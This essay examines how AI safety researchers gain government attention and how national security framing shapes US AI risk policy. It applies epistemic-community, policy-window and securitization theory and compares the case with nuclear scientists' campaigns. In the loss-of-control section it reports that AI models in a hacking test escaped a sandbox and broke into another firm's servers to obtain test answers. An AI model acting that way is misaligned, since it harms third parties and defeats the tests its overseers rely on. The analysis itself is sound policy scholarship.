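# How AI Safety Researchers Gain Government Attention, and What National Security Framing Does to AI Risk Policy

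## The two questions and the terms they need

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Since the 2010s some AI safety researchers have tried to persuade governments to act, often by presenting a danger to everyone as a danger to the nation. What governments later did can look quite different from what these researchers argued. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* announced a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that invites developers to give the US government early access to certain models because those models are good at hacking.

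That contrast raises two questions. How did the experts get officials' attention? And did the security argument change what officials heard, so that only some AI risks now attract tests, money and rules?

Comparing the two documents can't settle the second question, because different people wrote them for different purposes, and hacking ability matters to both, since an AI system that escaped human control would probably need it. The order's wording is a better clue, because it names adversaries and criminals as the threat and has no provision for a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

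### Models and risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected security partners in April 2026. The June order uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Biological risk was already a concern in April, when OpenAI restricted its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, on biosecurity grounds (R&D World, 2026).

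Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to cause harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this "malicious use" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with input from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They find that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

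Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions and cannot be reliably stopped. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes a small real example that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. The models found a flaw unknown to the company, reached the internet, worked out that the test answers were probably on the servers of another firm, Hugging Face, and broke in to get them. The episode fits the first half of the definition better than the second, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Anthropic then found three break-ins by its own models, but these are weaker examples because an outside contractor had left the internet connection open by mistake and Anthropic found no sign that the models were trying to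 cheat.

Other writers define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and they judged from evidence before December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares that definition with the one in the European Union's code of practice, which depends only on whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the definitions in the literature and found them too varied to yield a common one.

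Social harms include discrimination, job loss, privacy violations and concentration of economic power. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online labour platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after the release of ChatGPT. Social harms can overlap with misuse. For example, a fake intimate image is both a misuse of AI and a violation of privacy.

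The 2025 edition of the same survey covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these topics but kept the labour market. Its writers said they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier and to complement a United Nations panel with a broader brief. This is the kind of change the second question is about, though it doesn't prove that security concerns crowded out social harms.

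### Frames and agendas

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some of its features and so suggests who should deal with it and how. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were framed in at least three ways. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, quote Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who expected many in his field to see the Anthropic case as "sloppy" and noted that an ordinary security firm could face lawsuits and regulators for such mistakes. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, spoke of a new category of risk that the military should recognise while using advanced models to protect its own systems. Daniel Remler, formerly of the State Department, saw the break-ins as a preview of what Chinese models would soon do to American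 organisations and wanted wider access to AI tools for defence. Martin's description points towards courts and regulators, Allen's towards the armed forces, and Remler's towards a programme to equip defenders against a rival state.

Agenda-setting is the process by which an issue becomes something officials work on. For instance, world leaders at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 called for a shared evidence base on AI, and the survey by Bengio and colleagues is one result. Governments nominated experts to advise on the survey, and staff at a British government institute serve as its secretariat, so their jobs now include a topic that officials could previously ignore.

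The first question is mainly about agenda-setting and the second about frames. The distinction matters because officials may take up AI as an issue but work on a version of it that the researchers thought secondary.

### What the national security label brings

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers made an early case for the security frame at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), they argued that the debates about AI bias and extinction were obscuring a class of "catastrophic" risks that fall between the two. They defined a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response, and an existential disaster as one that overwhelms every state. The natural audience for a report on catastrophes is the part of government that plans for attacks and disasters, and Drexel and Withers addressed the departments of Defense, State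 and Homeland Security. They also included loss of control, as one of many technical problems.

The June order does not define "national security". In practice the phrase matters because it brings particular agencies, secrecy, budgets and legal powers.

The agencies involved have changed. The US Commerce Department already ran a voluntary programme to evaluate models before release. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that, under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models the new evaluations may include, and Commerce becomes one of several bodies involved. Three days after the order, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose addressees include the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI.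 However, the national security label does not determine the policy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), this memorandum replaced one on the same subject from the Biden administration, which the Trump White House accused of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The benchmark for hacking ability is classified. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had still not published it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This makes influence harder to study, because the withheld documents would show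 which risks officials test for.

The effect on budgets is less clear. The order created no new fund. It directed the budget office to look for existing grant programmes with money to spare for tools that find software flaws, and it made everything subject to available appropriations. At least at first, the label offers a claim on money that agencies already have.

National security framing has had its most abrupt effect on the use of legal powers. The order says its terms can't be used to create a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later the government, citing national security authorities, used an export control directive to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports the company's complaint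 that the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around one model's safety controls. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. A government that holds such powers can get substantial cooperation from companies even when a scheme is formally voluntary.

### Five measures of attention

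Official attention leaves traces of five kinds, and each can be checked separately for misuse, loss of control and social harms.

1. Mentions: the risk appears in speeches, strategies, laws or orders.
2. Staff: officials have the risk as their job. The US testing centre at the Commerce Department is a poor case. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes a director hired and fired within days in April 2026, a successor who left after a few months, and no permanent head since.
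3. Money: the same centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.
4. Tests, whether required or agreed: by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.
5. Binding rules: law or directive compels someone to act, as the export control directive compelled Anthropic.

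What a test measures matters as much as whether it exists, because tests can address different risks. The June order's benchmark measures hacking ability and, given the threats listed in the order, mostly addresses concern about misuse. By contrast, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December 2026 several large companies agreed with the administration on dates for hiring outside auditors and for announcing controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". That agreement is much closer to addressing loss of control.

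Mentions are the easiest trace to collect and the weakest evidence of influence, because they require almost no commitment from officials. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dismisses the June memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service". Whether or not that is fair, the language alone could not disprove it. Mentions can also be ambiguous. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports one policy practitioner's view that loss of control remains "poorly defined to date", so two officials who both use the phrase may have different dangers in mind. Nor does a mention show where an official learned the term, which may have come from a safety researcher, a company or a newspaper.

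Staff, money, tests and rules are better evidence because officials give something up to provide them. But even a binding rule shows only that officials cared about an issue, not that researchers persuaded them.

### Why expert influence is hard to isolate

Experts influenced a policy if officials would have acted differently had the experts kept quiet. Nobody can observe what the officials would have done, and in this case at least four other things changed while the researchers were lobbying.

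The first is the technology itself. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies the catalyst for the June order as models that can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. R&D World reports that Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws across roughly 50 partner organisations. Officials didn't need a theory of AI risk to find that alarming. But researchers may have spent the preceding years teaching officials what to look for, in which case the model triggered the order and the researchers' work was part of the reason officials responded. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

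The second is company lobbying. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* adds that the early-access period shrank from 90 days in that draft to 30. Trump signed the order less than two weeks after the planned date, too soon for changes in the technology to explain the cut. Lobbying is therefore a plausible cause of the order's weakness, though it explains little about why there was an order at all.

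Companies and experts also overlap. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If a minister found that statement persuasive, it is unclear which signatures made it so.

Elections are a third cause, and one that is easier to assess. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI soon after taking office in January 2025, then took a more cautious line in June 2026. A change of president can explain the first move but not the second, which the same president made.

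Rivalry with China gives officials a reason to learn what a hostile model could do, but also a reason not to slow American companies down. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models for anyone to download. It soon charged about $0.87 per million output tokens (the units of text a model produces) for the top version, while OpenAI charged $30 for its flagship.

These causes also reinforce one another. A new model that is good at hacking frightens officials directly, gives researchers a new example to cite, and makes a Chinese equivalent easier to imagine. Government attention would rise after its release regardless of how much the researchers had influenced officials.

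Different kinds of evidence help with different parts of the problem. Theory can specify in advance what expert persuasion should look like, and so what would count as evidence against it. Historians can trace who convinced whom in cases such as that of the nuclear scientists, because the archives are open and the outcomes are known, but there are few such cases and the technology was different. Comparison with other global dangers can show whether a security label tends to bring action or only alarm. Studies of the expert network reveal who had access and who paid for it, but access is only a precondition of influence.

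Country cases help especially with the technology problem. Britain, the United States and China all faced roughly the same models at the same time, so differences in what they did must come from something else, such as their politics or their advisers. Text analysis can date a change in official language, but it measures only mentions. Experiments deal with rival causes most cleanly, because when messages are assigned at random, neither an election nor a new model can explain the difference between groups. But they measure readers' responses to a message, not changes in budgets or laws. In surveys and interviews, researchers can ask officials and voters directly what moved them, but people don't always know, and an official who listened to a lobbyist may prefer to credit a scientist.

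## Theory: how experts persuade governments and what a security label does

The political scientist Peter Haas observed that officials facing a technical problem often don't know what is in their own country's interest. A minister negotiating a treaty to protect the ozone layer, for example, can't observe the ozone layer directly and has to learn from someone else what the country stands to gain or lose. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on cooperation between states, Haas (1992) argued that control over such knowledge is a form of power.

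He called the suppliers an epistemic community: a network of recognised experts whose knowledge officials rely on and who share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act
2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
3. standards for judging whether a claim in their field is sound
4. a policy project, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off

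Haas counts economists as a whole as a profession rather than an epistemic community because they lack shared values, though he allows that a school such as the Keynesians could be one. Interest groups, he says, lack shared causal beliefs. He argued that if new evidence undermined an epistemic community's account of the causes, its members would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. AI safety researchers may not qualify as an epistemic community. They share a fear of catastrophe, but they can't agree on a definition of loss of control, so they may not agree on what would prove or disprove it either.

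The process Haas describes begins when officials are uncertain about how something works, such as how a chemical damages the stratosphere. The rules of thumb they use to guess a rival's intentions don't help with this, so they need an explanation of how the damage happens. They may not notice that they lack one until there is a shock. After a shock, leaders can't easily tell who their allies will be or which policy will keep them in office, and established procedures may break down, so they lack their usual guides to behaviour. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when one of their findings reaches the news.

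Officials then look for advice, and Haas's contributors disagreed about why. Those who drew on organisation theory assumed that officials defer to people with credible technical knowledge, while others assumed that leaders defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. Haas accepts that a leader may want experts to justify a decision or share the blame for it, but says that experts hired for such reasons sometimes move policy in a direction the leader hadn't planned. The disagreement matters for AI because a government that already wanted to restrict exports to China could invite safety researchers to explain why that is prudent. To anyone outside the meetings, the researchers would appear to have influenced the policy.

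Next, the experts shape what officials see as the state's interests. Suppose a government sees AI as an export industry and wants its companies to move fast. An adviser then convinces ministers that a foreign army could use a stolen copy of the best model. The ministers' goals haven't changed, but they now want better data centre security and perhaps slower releases. Experts also narrow the options by explaining which ones can't work.

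Finally, members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats. They no longer have to wait for governments to consult them, and their influence can last until a later crisis discredits their advice.

Haas thought that how far a state follows its experts depends partly on the distribution of power between states. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in the same collection, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from intense politics. Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control, also in the collection, is closer to the AI case. When evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the outcome. Experts' influence also doesn't depend on their being right, and Haas explicitly studied the political effect of their advice, not whether it was correct.

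If the theory holds for AI, experts should have the most influence after shocks, on questions so new that officials have no settled view, and in countries where the experts hold posts. The theory would be less plausible if governments with and without such experts adopted the same policies, or if officials changed their vocabulary but kept their old aims. Haas proposed a laborious test in which researchers identify the expert community's members, use early publications and testimony to establish what they believed, trace what they did, and name a credible alternative policy that their influence ruled out.

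### Policy windows

In Haas's account, officials have questions and experts supply answers. John Kingdon, another political scientist, nearly reversed this order in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. His theory grew out of the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which solutions go "looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a phrase that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes from the original.

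Kingdon described three parallel streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years with no official interested. The politics stream includes the national mood, interest groups and changes of government. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a 2024 book on the theory, describe a policy window as an often brief opportunity to join the three streams. The person who joins them is called a policy entrepreneur. Attention can move on before anyone has time to think through the options, so Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that a solution may have to exist before officials notice the problem. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

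The US order of June 2026 on advanced AI may fit Kingdon's model too easily. Claude Mythos and similar models supplied the problem, the Commerce Department's voluntary testing programme supplied something like a solution, and the politics included lobbying by technology leaders. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, says that Kingdon's concepts are popular because they are flexible, but that this is also their weakness, because most scholars apply them superficially. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) object that it isn't clear in advance who the actors in each stream are. With hindsight, scholars can describe almost any event as a window and almost any busy person as an entrepreneur.

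Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, reply that the theory now has a testable core: agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready to join, and an entrepreneur promotes the change. They admit that scholars can still use the framework to tell stories, but say those who do can no longer blame a lack of better tools. Because the hypothesis is about likelihood, a single exception wouldn't refute it. It would count against the hypothesis if, across many windows, AI proposals with a finished draft and a determined sponsor did no better than improvised ones. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg also note that the theory needs adjusting outside the United States, because parties matter more in parliamentary systems such as Britain's, and specialists in autocracies tend to favour what they expect the leader to approve.

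The dates of documents could help test whether Kingdon's or Haas's theory fits better. If Kingdon is right, the measures officials adopt after a shock should resemble proposals written before it, whereas if Haas is right, they should reflect advice officials sought once they were confused. The answer may differ by risk. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that the usual version of Kingdon's theory ignores situations of high epistemic uncertainty, where the relevant knowledge is missing. Loss of control looks like one of these situations, but software flaws don't, since security engineers have been finding and fixing them for decades.

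### The adviser's role

Haas and Kingdon mostly have in mind experts who want a particular kind of policy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke, a scholar of science policy, describes four roles that experts can take. A pure scientist does research and stays out of politics, though Pielke doubts that such people exist for long. A science arbiter answers a decision maker's factual questions. An issue advocate tries to reduce the choice, often to one option. An honest broker clarifies or widens the options, much as a travel website lists flights without recommending a destination. Pielke also warns against the stealth advocate, who pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science.

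A review of Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* in American Scientist says the roles depend partly on which view of democracy one holds. In one view, experts compete like any other interest group, and in the other, they set out choices for decision makers.

An expert's right role also depends on whether people agree about the goal. When a tornado is approaching, everybody wants to survive and mainly needs to know where it is heading. In abortion policy, people disagree about values, and no measurement will settle the disagreement. Preventing AI-made pathogens resembles the tornado case, since hardly anyone wants them. Slowing AI development is closer to abortion policy, because two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much medical progress to give up for a lower chance of catastrophe. A researcher who says the science requires a slowdown therefore risks stealth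 advocacy, even if sincere.

Pielke offers more advice than prediction, but he implies that stealth advocacy damages science and warns that advisory bodies may lose legitimacy when they turn to advocacy. His view would be weakened if officials trusted AI researchers just as much after learning that the researchers had concealed a policy aim. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* challenges the ideal of the honest broker. It draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency, and that a "thoughtful partisan" can accept this and still help people solve a shared problem. If so, what matters is whether advisers are open about their commitments, and a survey of officials could test whether they agree.

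### Securitization

An expert who has convinced officials that a risk is serious still has to tell them what kind of problem it is. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, leading members of the Copenhagen School, argued in a 1998 book that "security" is one such kind, and that people turn an issue into a security problem by talking about it in a certain way. *Conceptualizing Security*, published by E-International Relations, quotes Wæver's later statement that security is a quality "not of threats but of their handling".

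Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists its parts. If a president told Congress that foreign agents were about to steal a model that could disable the power grid, and asked for authority to place guards in private laboratories, the president would be the securitizing actor and Congress would be the audience. The nation would be the referent object, the thing said to need protection. The theft would be the existential threat, and the guards would be the exceptional measure.

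An introduction to the theory from the online publisher E-International Relations quotes the theory's founders, who compare such a statement to a bet or a promise, where saying the words does something. The president's statement is only a "securitizing move" until the audience agrees. The theory does not address whether the grid is really in danger.

Security language and exceptional measures don't always occur together, as two US measures of June 2026 show. The order named adversaries and criminals but asked companies for voluntary cooperation, so it used security language while containing little that was exceptional. The export control directive ten days later was an exceptional measure, but by Anthropic's account it came with little explanation of the threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells allow for cases like the directive, because in their account officials can also securitize an issue by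 handling it as a threat. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, treats AI securitization as a spectrum, which suits such cases better than a yes-or-no classification.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

People can worry about safety without naming an enemy. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates talk about direct causes of harm (threat logic) from talk about the conditions that make harm possible (risk logic). People using threat logic name an enemy and call for emergency action, while those using risk logic call for precaution. The first three rows of the table below follow a scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted from Mark Rhinard and colleagues, and the last row applies it to an invented case.

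| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Something is about to harm us directly | Certain conditions could lead to harm | This is a manageable problem among others |
| Aim | Defend against the threat | Govern better and build resilience | Get the best balance of goods |
| What it justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Safety margins and other precautions | Compromise |
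| A model that is good at hacking | Keep it from Chinese intelligence | Delay release until engineers have fixed widely used software | Decide how software makers and users should share the cost of damage |

Scholars disagree about the middle column, risk politics. Corry considers it distinct from securitization, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as a milder form. If Corry is right, a researcher who asks for safety margins and regular testing isn't securitizing AI, and it would be unfair to blame them for an arms race on the ground that all security talk is alike. But a minister can still repeat a risk argument as a threat, so the researcher's wording gives only limited protection against securitization.

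Both logics have drawbacks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that threat logic sustains a permanent sense of crisis, strengthens surveillance and diverts resources from other priorities. Risk logic can make insecurity feel normal, because there is no enemy whose defeat would end it. They would like AI to move from risk logic towards ordinary politics over time, and point out that aviation and pharmaceutical companies already report test results to governments without anyone declaring an emergency. The argument against relying on ordinary politics is that it works by compromising and correcting mistakes, and some of the harms that safety researchers fear would leave nobody to correct them.

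Dramatic language is a poor predictor of whether governments will adopt exceptional measures or routine ones. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article on climate change, argues that talk of apocalypse has rarely led to exceptional measures and has instead supported piecemeal, technocratic solutions typical of risk management. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction may likewise lead to routine measures such as reporting requirements.

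### Protecting a nation or protecting everyone

*The Securitisation of Climate Change*, a comparison of four countries by Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann, classifies security claims both by the scale of what they protect (a territory, individuals or the planet) and by whether they use threat or risk logic. AI claims vary in the same two ways. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, for instance, class the 2023 extinction statement as a global threat claim and the statements of an international group of AI scientists as global risk claims.

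Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, here usually humanity. The term comes from *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), by Buzan and Wæver. Earlier work by the Copenhagen School had explained that most security politics happens at the level of states and similar groups because they can easily cast each other as threats, and because it is hard to find an audience for claims on behalf of individuals or the whole system. Humanity has no outside rival to unite it. It also has no government, so anyone who speaks for it must persuade several states that distrust each other.

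National and global security can support each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-aided biological weapons on its own soil, so it requires developers to limit what their models can do in biology and tightens the screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures also make people in other countries safer, even though that wasn't their purpose. The same can happen when the motive is rivalry. If the United States makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also note that states first gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a convention against them. National action may be an easier first step because a state already has the staff and authority to carry it out.

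National framing does harm when the state's main fear is falling behind. Governments may then militarise AI, spend more on the race and take less care, and agreements become harder to reach. At the extreme, a state might attack a rival's data centres before the rival completes a decisive system. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) discusses Nathan Sears's use of securitization theory. Sears argued that national framing tends to prevail over global framing.

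Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic. They think the result depends less on who is to be protected than on how officials describe the danger and what they do about it. Self-interest can lead officials towards cooperation if they mainly fear what AI could do, because a cyberattack, a pathogen or an uncontrolled system would hurt each state as well as all of them. It probably won't if they mainly fear a rival. The same measure can respond to either fear. For example, tighter security around a company's models protects a national lead, which the leading country could use either to slow down and test or to develop AI faster.

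### Four AI risks compared

The theory lets us ask in advance which AI risks will suit a security frame. Four risks serve as examples. The first is pathogen design, in which someone uses a model to make a dangerous virus. The second is weight theft, in which someone copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are enough to run the model on suitable computers. The third is loss of control. The fourth is biased fraud detection, in which the software a welfare office uses to choose claimants for fraud checks wrongly picks out members of one ethnic group more often than others. The agencies in the table are American.

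| Risk | Who is threatened | By whom | Remedy | Which agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen design | The population, at home and abroad | Terrorists or a hostile state | Safeguards in models, screening of DNA orders | Homeland Security |
| Weight theft | The nation's lead and its defences | A rival's spies | Tighter security at AI companies | Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies |
| Loss of control | Everyone, including the developer | An AI system, perhaps with no hostile person behind it | Testing, limits on what systems may do, perhaps slower development | No obvious owner; the Commerce Department's testing centre is closest |
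| Biased welfare software | Some claimants | A government office | Audits, appeals, compensation | Welfare departments, courts |

Theft of model weights fits threat logic best. It involves a foreign culprit and a national loss, agencies already exist to catch spies, and preventing it does not weaken the nation against its rival. But the theft itself injures nobody, and the harm depends on what the thief does next. Pathogen design fits nearly as well because it involves mass death and a human enemy, but domestic companies and laboratories bear some of the cost of prevention and may resist.

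Loss of control has the largest possible referent object but fits the rest of the pattern badly. The source of the danger may be a company that the government regards as a national asset, and slowing down looks like disarmament if a rival keeps going. An official can make the threat fit better by adding an enemy, for example by saying that a careless foreign laboratory will lose control first. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, did something like this when he treated the July 2026 break-ins as a warning about Chinese models.

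With the biased software, the state harms some of its own people, which reverses the usual roles. The nation's survival isn't in question, and giving the state exceptional powers could make the harm worse.

It follows that agencies using threat logic are likely to give priority to theft and pathogen design, then loss of control, then social harms. Security agencies are likely to give the first two staff, money and compulsory tests. They will probably mention loss of control more readily than they bind anyone to prevent it, and prefer remedies that don't slow their own country's industry. Loss of control is likely to get much more attention in agencies that use risk logic, because people can argue that conditions are dangerous without identifying an enemy. Security language probably won't help efforts to address biased software in either kind of agency. It is less certain whether it would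 harm them. It would if security work took over the same budget or the same minister's time, but courts and welfare departments might continue their work on bias unaffected.

Another possible explanation for this ranking is that officials find theft and pathogens easier to understand and the remedies more familiar. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing risks that are equally well documented but differ in whether an enemy is behind them. The July 2026 break-ins help with this comparison because they resembled ordinary hacking, except that no person had ordered them. If governments respond much more weakly to such cases than to similar intrusions by foreign spies, framing is the more likely explanation.

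The evidence so far is mixed. The June order's focus on hackers fits the ranking, but the prediction was made after the order, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction. The December 2026 agreement on auditors and controls fits less well, because it comes close to addressing loss of control. A defender of the theory could answer that the companies agreed to these controls without a law compelling them, and that the theory predicts this kind of weak response to loss of control.

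### Can the theory be wrong?

That answer shows how easily securitization theory can accommodate evidence that seems to contradict it. An analyst can conclude that the audience accepted a warning if exceptional measures follow, and rejected it if they don't. But when the measures are the only evidence of acceptance, acceptance can't explain them. *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*, an essay published by E-International Relations, similarly argues that scholars have applied the theory to subjects from migration to AIDS without arriving at a coherent method. When apocalyptic talk about climate change did not bring exceptional measures, scholars could account for this by adding risk logic to the theory. They may well be right, but a theory that includes both security logic and risk logic can explain the outcome whether or not exceptional measures follow.

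One defence of the Copenhagen School is that it wanted to describe what it means to treat something as a security matter and never promised forecasts. This is fair to the founders, but it leaves open whether security framing changes policy.

A better reply uses the conditions that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde said make a security claim more likely to succeed: the claim follows a familiar pattern, the speaker has authority, and the danger resembles things that people already regard as threatening. An analyst can rate all three before knowing the outcome, then use surveys or votes to measure whether the audience accepted the claim, separately from what the government did. The analyst must also decide beforehand which logic an agency is likely to use, for example by assigning threat logic to defence and intelligence bodies and risk logic to civilian regulators. Otherwise the analyst could explain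 any response to loss of control, strong or weak, by choosing the logic that fits it. Once the logic is fixed, the ranking would be proved wrong if intelligence agencies put as much money and compulsory testing into loss of control, presented without a foreign enemy, as they put into the theft of weights.

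## Historical case studies: nuclear scientists and the governments they advised

The physicists who built the atomic bomb believed, as AI safety researchers do now, that a technology they understood unusually well endangered everyone. Some spent decades trying to persuade governments to control it. But governments owned the bomb and employed many of its inventors, whereas private companies build frontier AI models. The physicists had little trouble getting officials to work on nuclear weapons, but found it much harder to get them to work on the danger to everyone.

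### Following an idea into a decision

Process tracing is a method in which a researcher follows an idea from person to person until it reaches a decision. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, does this for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. The argument that scientists helped bring about the treaty has four links:

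1. American scientists came to believe that missile defences would feed the arms race and make war more likely.
2. They convinced influential Soviet scientists.
3. The Soviet scientists took the argument to their leaders.
4. The leaders agreed to limits because of it.

Each step in a claimed chain of influence needs its own evidence. If the Soviet scientists had no way of reaching their leaders, the claim would fail, but proof that they met wouldn't establish influence. Political scientists call this a hoop test, meaning that a claim must pass it, but passing adds little support. A "smoking gun" would be something like minutes in which a minister drops an objection after hearing a particular scientist. When the records are secret, the lack of such evidence is only weak evidence against influence.

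Process tracing is better at showing how an idea reached a decision than at showing that the idea made a difference, and one case can't show how often experts succeed. A commenter on Rani's study warned against choosing a case because it was a triumph, and Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much such efforts can achieve at their best. The campaign for international control of atomic energy is a useful comparison because it failed.

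### International control, 1944 to 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt separately in 1944. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, so that the powers could agree on controls before an arms race began. Churchill and Roosevelt could have adopted his plan, but in September they decided to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr wasn't leaking information.

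Other scientists wanted to go further. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* describes a movement for a world government that alone would possess nuclear weapons. The movement began before the first bomb test. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, also came to think that only a world government with control over atomic energy could guarantee humanity's long-term survival.

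The scientists' authority depended partly on how people saw the bomb. *Redefining Science* (Rubinson, 2016) notes that many American officers and policymakers thought it a fairly conventional weapon. To those who saw it as a turning point in history, it seemed natural that its creators should help decide what to do with it. AI researchers who warn of catastrophe gain standing in the same way. Critics can fairly point this out, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

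After the war, the scientists succeeded in domestic policy. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the military control of atomic energy policy, and helped pass the McMahon Act, which gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. By the five measures of attention, this was the strongest kind of success, because it produced a binding rule with staff and money. But Rubinson finds that the civilians who ended up in charge could be as militaristic as anyone else in the security establishment.

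The scientists did not achieve international control of nuclear weapons. In March 1946 a State Department committee published a plan that owed much to Oppenheimer, under which an international authority would own the mines and plants needed to make bombs. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of it to the United Nations in June. The United States would place its weapons production under the authority, and other countries would open their facilities to it and promise not to make bombs. Baruch added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,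 but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

Rubinson blames American officials, who he says turned Oppenheimer's proposal into propaganda by insisting on conditions that would lock in US superiority. Those conditions explain why Moscow disliked the plan, but Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. Either way, each government judged a plan meant to protect everyone by how it would affect its own position against the other. Nathan Sears could therefore use the episode to argue that presenting a danger as a threat to the nation tends to win out over presenting it as a threat to the world.

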